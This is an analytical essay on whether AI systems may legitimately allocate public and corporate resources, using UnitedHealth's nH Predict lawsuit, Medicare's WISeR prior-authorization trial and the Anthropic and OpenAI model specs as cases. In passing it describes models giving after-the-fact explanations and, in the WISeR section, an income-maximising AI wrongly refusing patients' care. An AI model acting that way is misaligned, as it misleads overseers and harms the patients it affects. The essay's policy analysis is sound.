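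A model can explain its choice in plain English, but it may have made up the explanation afterward. Caputo notes that American agencies must give their true reasons. He hopes that methods for inspecting a model's internal workings and its written reasoning could eventually give better assurance about an AI's reasons than courts have about a human official's. If that happened, one of the main objections to using these models would be much weaker.

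The relevance condition requires reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to sharing limited resources. Software can apply a list of permitted reasons, and testers can check whether forbidden factors, such as an applicant's nationality or the layout of a form, influence its decisions. But whether the list is acceptable depends on the people who have to live with it. A system could predict that they would agree to it, but that prediction wouldn't bind them as their agreement would.

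A system might be better than a committee at revising a ranking. If a new trial showed that the drug worked less well than expected, software could recalculate the ranking the same day. But a patient might accept the facts and still think γ is too high. She would need to appeal to somebody with the authority to change it, because the same system using the same formula would give her the same answer.

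The last condition requires public or voluntary regulation to ensure that the body meets the other three. An AI system can't provide this for itself, because a faulty system might approve its own faults. A court, a regulator or the supervisory council that Sætra proposes could provide it.

A well-designed institution could therefore use an AI system and still meet all four conditions. NICE also meets them as an institution, since nobody can directly observe how its committee members reason. This is probably the best argument for delegating more to machines. But the conditions don't require that citizens have an equal say. A body could publish good reasons, hear appeals and submit to a regulator whether it applied a γ of 0 or 3. Meeting the four conditions can make a limited power acceptable, but it doesn't give the body a mandate to exercise that power.

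In *Are public decisions made by artificial intelligence democratically okay?*, an interview from the Swedish research institute IFFS, the political scientist Eva Erman says that there must be a human somewhere in the chain whom others can hold accountable. She finds it very difficult to see how AI could legislate legitimately, but thinks that different standards may apply to administrative decisions. That would allow more automation in paying a grant than in deciding what the grant is for.

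Recall may be the easiest safeguard to lose. Rymon reports research on "skill fade", in which people who supervise automation lose the ability to do the work themselves. After ten years of automated budgets, a council might still have the legal right to switch off the system but no staff who could replace it. Sætra makes human backup a condition of his technocracy, and notes that many models trained on normal behaviour performed poorly during the pandemic. A council could check whether its staff can still prepare a budget without the system by requiring them to do so every few years, though this would cost money.

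### Values laundering

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that government agencies need expertise to solve complex problems, but that the more expert they become, the harder it is for courts, legislators and the public to understand and control them. He thinks AI could help both with supplying expertise and with making agencies easier to understand and control, depending on the kind of decision.

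He expects it to help most with large numbers of claims under fairly clear rules, for example by checking whether an applicant's illness meets the legal definition of disability. It could also help agencies process the scientific evidence for an air-quality standard. He sees the most serious risk in choices between values, such as how far to cut emissions if the cuts would disrupt production. These choices need democratic approval, which no technical system can supply. A system that makes them without human participation risks what he calls "values laundering", in which a value judgement passes for a neutral calculation.

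In the £30 million case, a contractor might set γ at 2 without telling anyone. The council could then announce that "the system found that cash payments produce the greatest benefit". Patients who complained would end up arguing about software, and councillors could say that they had only followed the evidence. People can do this without AI, and Caputo notes that scientific advice to governments has faced the same criticism.

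His categories overlap, as he partly recognises. An agency that writes an air-quality standard has to estimate how many people a pollutant harms and decide how much cost is worth bearing to protect them. If officials let a system handle the whole standard because the subject is technical, the system will make that value judgement too. They would do better to look for value judgements within each task than to sort whole tasks into safe and unsafe.

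Caputo wants AI to clarify choices between values but leave people to make them. A system could set out the trade-offs and who would win and lose under each option. For the £30 million, it might show councillors that choosing the cash would mean 500 patients each lose two QALYs, and that choosing the drug would leave 10,000 households on £12,000 a year. It could also give the value of γ at which its ranking changes. The councillors would then have to vote knowing who would lose out.

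Such a summary can still steer the councillors. Beginning with the number of people who benefit favours the concerts, while beginning with years of life favours the drug. Caputo says designers must prevent this sort of manipulation, though he doesn't claim it will be easy. The council could let supporters of each programme check the summary before the vote. It could also give councillors the same facts in different orders and see whether the order affected their views.

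Politicians may not want the trade-off made public. Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt argued in *Tragic Choices* (1978) that societies often disguise decisions about who will live, because deciding openly would show a conflict with values they claim to hold. A minister might want an AI system because she could blame it for the decision. Disclosing the trade-off therefore probably has to be a legal duty, because those able to hide it may gain the most from hiding it.

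Caputo proposes several legal changes that could help. Agencies would keep a dossier on each system, with its purpose, test results and versions. If an update in effect changed the rule the system applied, the agency would have to go through a new public process. Raising γ from 1 to 1.5 would clearly require a new process. A new version of a language model might also require one if it moved money from patients to poor households, even though nobody had changed the instructions.

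He also proposes that courts defer to agencies that have properly audited their systems. This seems sensible for accuracy and bias, but an auditor can confirm that software applies a γ of 1 correctly without showing that 1 is an acceptable weight. A court that relied on the audit could approve a laundered value unless the dossier also recorded who chose it and with what authority.

Sometimes nobody with authority will choose. Caputo acknowledges that Congress often leaves such questions open because it lacks expertise, didn't foresee the problem or can't agree. Agencies then act without clear authority. A council that couldn't agree on the £30 million would lose the money if it waited. It could vote in advance for a default, such as the weights it last approved or a lottery between the drug and the cash. The default might be crude, but the system would be carrying out the council's decision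 rather than making its own.

### What people say they would accept

In 2021, researchers at IE University in Spain surveyed people in several countries about using AI in government. Lechterman reports that 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was above 75% in China, 40% in the United States and 31% in Britain. The survey took place before ChatGPT, so most respondents had probably never used a capable language model. Some may also have supported the idea mainly because they had a low opinion of politicians.

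People seem more cautious about delegation in experiments that compare specific arrangements. For *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people to judge European Union decisions made by politicians, by an AI system or by both together. Participants saw the existing arrangement, in which politicians decide alone, as the most open to citizens. They rated the process and results about as highly when politicians worked with AI as when politicians decided alone, but tended to regard decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

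Yoan Hermstrüwer and Pascal Langenbach found a similar pattern in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (2023), which described cases in policing, school admissions and the relocation of refugees. People rated decisions fairest when a machine made a prediction and humans were closely involved, and least fair when a machine decided alone. Engel concludes from this and other research that attitudes to AI depend on the context and that good design can change them. A later experiment he cites found that giving reasons made public decisions seem fairer.

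These findings matter to a government that wants people to comply with its decisions, but a popular system isn't necessarily legitimate. People might accept a system because they don't know what weights it uses, or because the authority used AI to persuade them to trust it. They might also reject a fair system because a newspaper made it sound sinister.

A vote, unlike a survey, can confer authority. Suppose 60% of residents voted in a referendum to let an AI system choose γ. The referendum would treat residents as equals, so the decision to delegate could meet the standard in the argument. But residents ten years later would have as much right to a say as those who voted, so the system's power would have to expire or be open to recall. Voters would also want to know which value of γ the system would choose. If they knew before the referendum, they could vote on the value itself.

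## Systems that act for companies

A company may spend £30 million of its own money developing a drug simply because it expects a profit, whereas a council needs a mandate to spend that much because the money belongs to the public. The company's directors needn't have a view on whether cash for poor households would do more good, so a system that advises them can do its job without ranking life extension against poverty relief. But it still needs a way to handle conflicts between profit and the interests of people who depend on the company.

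### Shareholders and stakeholders

The American economist Milton Friedman argued in a 1970 essay that executives work for a company's owners, who usually want it to make as much money as it can within the law and "ethical custom". One of his examples was an executive who tries to reduce poverty by hiring unemployed people instead of better-qualified applicants. Friedman thought this executive was spending other people's money on a public purpose, in effect taxing them and deciding how to use the tax without being elected to do either. The same objection would apply to an AI system that diverted a company's profits to the worst-off on its own initiative, and it resembles the argument against letting a machine choose a government's weights.

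On the stakeholder view, which the philosopher R. Edward Freeman set out in the 1980s, managers should serve the company's workers, customers, suppliers and neighbours as well as its shareholders. British law requires directors to consider employees and the community while promoting the company's success for its shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic both run their businesses as public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of other people the company affects. Neither kind of law sets how much weight directors must give each group.

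Suppose a pharmacy chain asks a system whether to close a branch in a poor district. The branch loses £200,000 a year, and closing it would cost 2,000 customers £150 each in time and bus fares, or £300,000 in total. (The figures are invented.) On Friedman's view, the chain should close it. A stakeholder rule might be

score = profit + k × (benefit to customers),

where k is how much a customer's pound counts against a shareholder's. The branch stays open if k is above two-thirds. If the chain also gave these customers a distributional weight of 2 because they are poor, it would stay open at any k above one-third. A company that told its system to "consider" customers without choosing k would leave the decision to whoever wrote the code.

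Friedman's defenders can reply that if the public wants the branch, the council can subsidise it, so taxpayers pay instead of shareholders. This reply is good where governments work well, but weaker where companies have helped to write the law. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales proposed a middle position in 2017. They pointed out that shareholders care about things other than money, and argued that a company should pursue what its shareholders want even if this lowers its value. A shareholder who wants the branch open can't reopen it with her dividend, so the chain could ask its shareholders to vote on k.

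A company may also choose to ignore the people it harms. Korinek and Balwit describe a manager whose recommendation model keeps people on a social network for longer. When he discovers that the model also increases political polarisation, he leaves it unchanged. Any remedy then has to come from outside the company, such as through regulation or social pressure. LaCroix (2026) adds in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that the people a system affects most may have the least power to correct it.

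### Forecasts that may end nursing care

Customers can usually leave a pharmacy chain they dislike, but a patient recovering from a fall can't easily change insurer halfway through her treatment. Medicare, the American public insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people, covers about 67 million. Roughly half have Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. The government pays these insurers a largely fixed amount for each member, so they can keep part of what they don't spend on care.

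UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, owns a company called naviHealth, whose software nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. The HEALTH CARE un-covered newsletter article *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023, alleging that the company had used nH Predict in place of doctors to end their coverage.

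UnitedHealth Group denies this in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It says about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, use the software, nH Predict, to plan for patients' discharge and to help decide when to review their care. According to the company, coordinators can approve more care, but only doctors can refuse it. It says it employs about 122 doctors for this work and that they don't rely on nH Predict. Even on this account, the software can affect who gets care, because a patient whose review comes sooner could lose coverage sooner.

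The newsletter also cites internal documents in which naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. If the target applied to each patient, staff would have less than five hours' leeway on a predicted stay of 20 days, though they would have more if it applied to an average. Either way, the target turns a forecast of how long patients stay into a rule about how long they should stay. If earlier patients went home because their insurers stopped paying, those decisions would also shape the target for new patients.

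The widely reported 90% error rate for nH Predict comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of challenged denials were reversed but that only 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, out of 10,000 denials, 20 patients would appeal and 18 would win. Nobody would have checked the other 9,980 denials, and the people who appealed may have had the strongest cases. The true error rate could therefore be far below 90%, although many people with good cases may also have given up.

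In *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined 19 insurers' decisions from June 2024. The insurers and their contractors refused 12% of requests to enter a nursing facility. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of those. So of every 100 refusals, the insurers reversed about 17, and 82 were never appealed.

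naviHealth handled half of all the requests and refused 14%, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of its refusals on appeal, and UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its own, according to Becker's' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. These are not error rates for nH Predict, because they concern admission to a facility, and UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using the software for those requests in May 2023.

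The inspector general also found that nursing home residents had 40% of their requests refused, compared with 11% for everyone else. Some of this gap may be reasonable, since residents already receive some care. But frail residents may find it hard to appeal, so a process that relies on appeals to correct its mistakes could work worst for them.

### What the court will decide

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim ruled that federal law overrides most of the patients' claims, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). Two claims based on their contracts survived. UnitedHealth promised in its documents that clinical staff and doctors would make decisions about care, and the court will examine whether it kept that promise. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the Estate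 of Gene B. Lokken argues that members paid too much for their insurance because they didn't get the promised review. UnitedHealth could therefore win or lose regardless of whether 19 days of care was enough for Lokken.

In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the purpose of nH Predict, including whether it was meant to replace doctors. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) also covers the savings UnitedHealth expected on this kind of care when it bought naviHealth, but not the software's source code or data. The company had objected that ordinary profit maximisation isn't evidence of bad faith. Friedman would have agreed, but he also thought companies must compete without deception or fraud. If UnitedHealth knowingly promised that doctors would make the decisions and then let software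 make them, it would also have broken Friedman's rule.

No court has decided whether the allegations are true. In September 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth add a new defence based on a doctrine that limits lawsuits over prices companies have filed with regulators. Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a wider class of members, and the case should be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may slip, because the court has since asked both sides to propose extensions.

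### Contractors who share the savings

In traditional Medicare, the government pays for each treatment and rarely requires approval in advance. On 1 January 2026 it began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, a six-year trial of advance approval in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial covers treatments that officials consider prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. One private company in each state uses AI to help review requests.

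Medicare's spending gives good reason to suspect waste. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* reports calculations by KFF, a health research organisation, that Medicare's average spending per skin-substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. The treatments in the trial accounted for $12.3 billion of traditional Medicare's spending on outpatient and doctors' services that year, including $10.3 billion for skin substitutes.

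More controversially, the government pays the companies a percentage of what it would have spent on the treatments they refuse, as health economists explain in The Independent's *Medicare launches pilot program using AI to approve or deny treatment claims*. A licensed clinician must approve each refusal, and the government has said it will penalise companies for inappropriate decisions or high appeal rates, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry* (2026).

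A simple model shows how these terms set the trade-off. Let c be the price of a treatment, s the company's share of the saving and f the penalty for a wrongful refusal. Let p be the probability that the patient needs the treatment, and r the probability that somebody catches a wrongful refusal. If the company has to give up its share when that happens, refusing is profitable when

(1 − p × r) × s × c > p × r × f.

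Suppose, again with invented figures, that the treatment costs $2,000, the company keeps 10%, and the penalty is $1,800. If somebody catches every wrongful refusal, the company profits only from refusing treatments with less than a 10% chance of being necessary. If somebody catches only one in five, the company profits from refusing treatments with less than a 50% chance. To bring that limit back to 10%, the government would have to raise the penalty to $9,800.

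An AI system that maximised the company's income would apply the 50% limit even if nobody at the company had chosen it. The limit also does not account for how much a patient would suffer without the treatment. Refusing treatment to someone left in severe pain would cost the company no more than refusing it to someone left in mild discomfort, unless the penalty were larger for severe pain. The clinician's approval helps only if the clinician has the time and independence to disagree.

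The formula also pays companies more for refusing more expensive treatments. With a 10% share, a company would earn $2,120 by refusing an average skin-substitute service, but $30 by refusing a $300 injection. This is useful if the most expensive treatments are also the most wasteful, as may be true here, but it would be a poor rule for an expensive drug that worked.

Abolishing the reviews wouldn't remove financial incentives, because doctors earn more by giving more treatments. It might be fairer to pay the companies a flat fee for each review and have independent doctors check random samples of approvals and refusals. The flat fee would give companies a reason to rush, but no direct reason to favor approval or refusal.

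### Early results of WISeR

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country during the trial's first six months. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to other states, and the other treatments by 19.5%. The comparison is good evidence that the reviews reduced treatment, but Neprash said the researchers couldn't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The savings don't show which it was, because refusing a useful injection saves as much money as refusing a useless one.

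Delays caused some of the harm. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* reports an Ohio estimate that requests took two weeks instead of the intended 72 hours. In Texas, officials and the contractor estimated that 62% of requests were approved on the first attempt. Some of the rest may only have lacked paperwork, but those patients still had to wait.

Medicare's administrators ordered Virtix Health, the contractor in Washington state, to correct its slow reviews, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*. Within the trial's first three months, they asked at least four of the six companies for information or corrective plans, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. In June 2026, a House of Representatives committee voted to stop funding the trial, according to National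 Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026). The vote can't end the trial without further action by Congress.

### Whether contractors may exercise public power

The philosopher Chiara Cordelli would object to WISeR even if it caused no delays. In *The Privatized State* (2020), she argues that people who carry out public policy also have to interpret it, for example by deciding what counts as "necessary" care. These decisions change what citizens are entitled to, so whoever makes them must act in the name of all citizens. A private contractor can't do this, even with good intentions, because it acts on its own judgement and isn't part of the institutions through which citizens govern themselves together. She therefore wants constitutional limits on privatisation.

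The usual reply is that governments can buy skills they lack and control contractors through contracts. Private companies have processed Medicare claims since the programme began in the 1960s, and officials can inspect their work, demand corrections and replace them. If a contractor finds more waste for less money, the government can spend the savings on other patients or on poverty relief.

The economists Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny showed in 1997 that private contractors have a stronger incentive than public employees to cut costs, including by reducing quality in ways the contract doesn't cover. A contract can require an answer within 72 hours, and officials can check whether it arrives in time, but specifying when an injection is worth giving to a patient with an unusual history is much harder. The efficiency argument is therefore weakest for the decisions that require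 the most judgement, which are also the ones that worry Cordelli.

Her objection seems too broad if it rules out contractors who apply clear criteria, but it is persuasive when they make difficult refusals. Cohere Health, the contractor in Texas, says it uses its technology only to automate approvals. The government could go further by letting contractors approve straightforward requests and requiring public employees to decide the rest, which would remove much of the contractors' discretion. The government would also have to change how it pays them, because they now earn their share from refusals.

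Patients' consent doesn't solve the problem either. Mary Langley, a 70-year-old in Oklahoma, told HPPR that she had paid more for traditional Medicare because she didn't want to be at the mercy of private insurers. The trial then brought private reviewers into traditional Medicare.

### Gifts from AI companies

Companies and their foundations also give money to causes that governments fund. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, said in October 2025 that it would commit $25 billion to health and to protecting society against the risks of AI. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion within a year, partly on research into diseases such as Alzheimer's. In 2025 Microsoft promised schools, colleges and non-profits $4 billion in money and technology over five years, and Google promised $1 billion over three years for AI training and education at American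 universities.

The foundation's board chose its priorities, and most of its members also sit on the company's board. The same $25 billion could give $3,000 each to more than eight million poor households, but the board had no duty to compare the two uses. Friedman's objection to corporate charity doesn't fully apply, because the foundation is itself a major shareholder and is spending its own wealth. The public has some claim to a say, since charities receive tax advantages and must follow charitable purposes that state officials enforce. That claim supports oversight and disclosure more clearly than it supports a public vote on every grant.

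### Rules for a model with many customers

A company that develops a general-purpose model can affect far more decisions about who gets resources than it does through its own spending. If 200 councils and 50 insurers use the same model, a change in its training could shift the recommendations made to all of them at once. No council's voters could reverse that change, although a council could keep an older version for a time or choose another supplier.

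In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic generally gives its own instructions the most weight, followed by those of operators, who build products with the model, and then those of users. The order isn't strict, because operators can restrict what the model does for users but can't direct it against users' basic interests. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec likewise puts certain OpenAI rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'.

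On contested political questions, Anthropic wants Claude by default to give balanced information, use neutral language and generally not volunteer its own opinions. This restraint applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear. OpenAI similarly asks its models to describe significant views fairly and not to take a definite side on most moral questions. Both companies warn against false balance when the facts are clear.

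These rules suit a conversation about the £30 million case, in which a model can explain the arguments for both the drug and the cash. They help less if the model has to choose one, because no way of spending the money is neutral. Neither document sets γ, the degree of priority for the worst-off. An elected council can therefore set its own, which is better than having a developer choose one for every customer. But without a fixed value, an insurer can also ask for forecasts that help it to shorten patients' stays, as long as the request looks like legitimate business.

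In that case the insurer is the operator and its care coordinator is the user. The patient is neither, so she can't give the model instructions. Anthropic asks Claude to care about the interests of people in her position, but she can't enforce that request and may not know which model the insurer uses. Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models, so a specialised version used by a government or company may follow different rules. A council or insurer could write the relevant rules into its contract and publish them, so that patients could at least see what they were entitled to.
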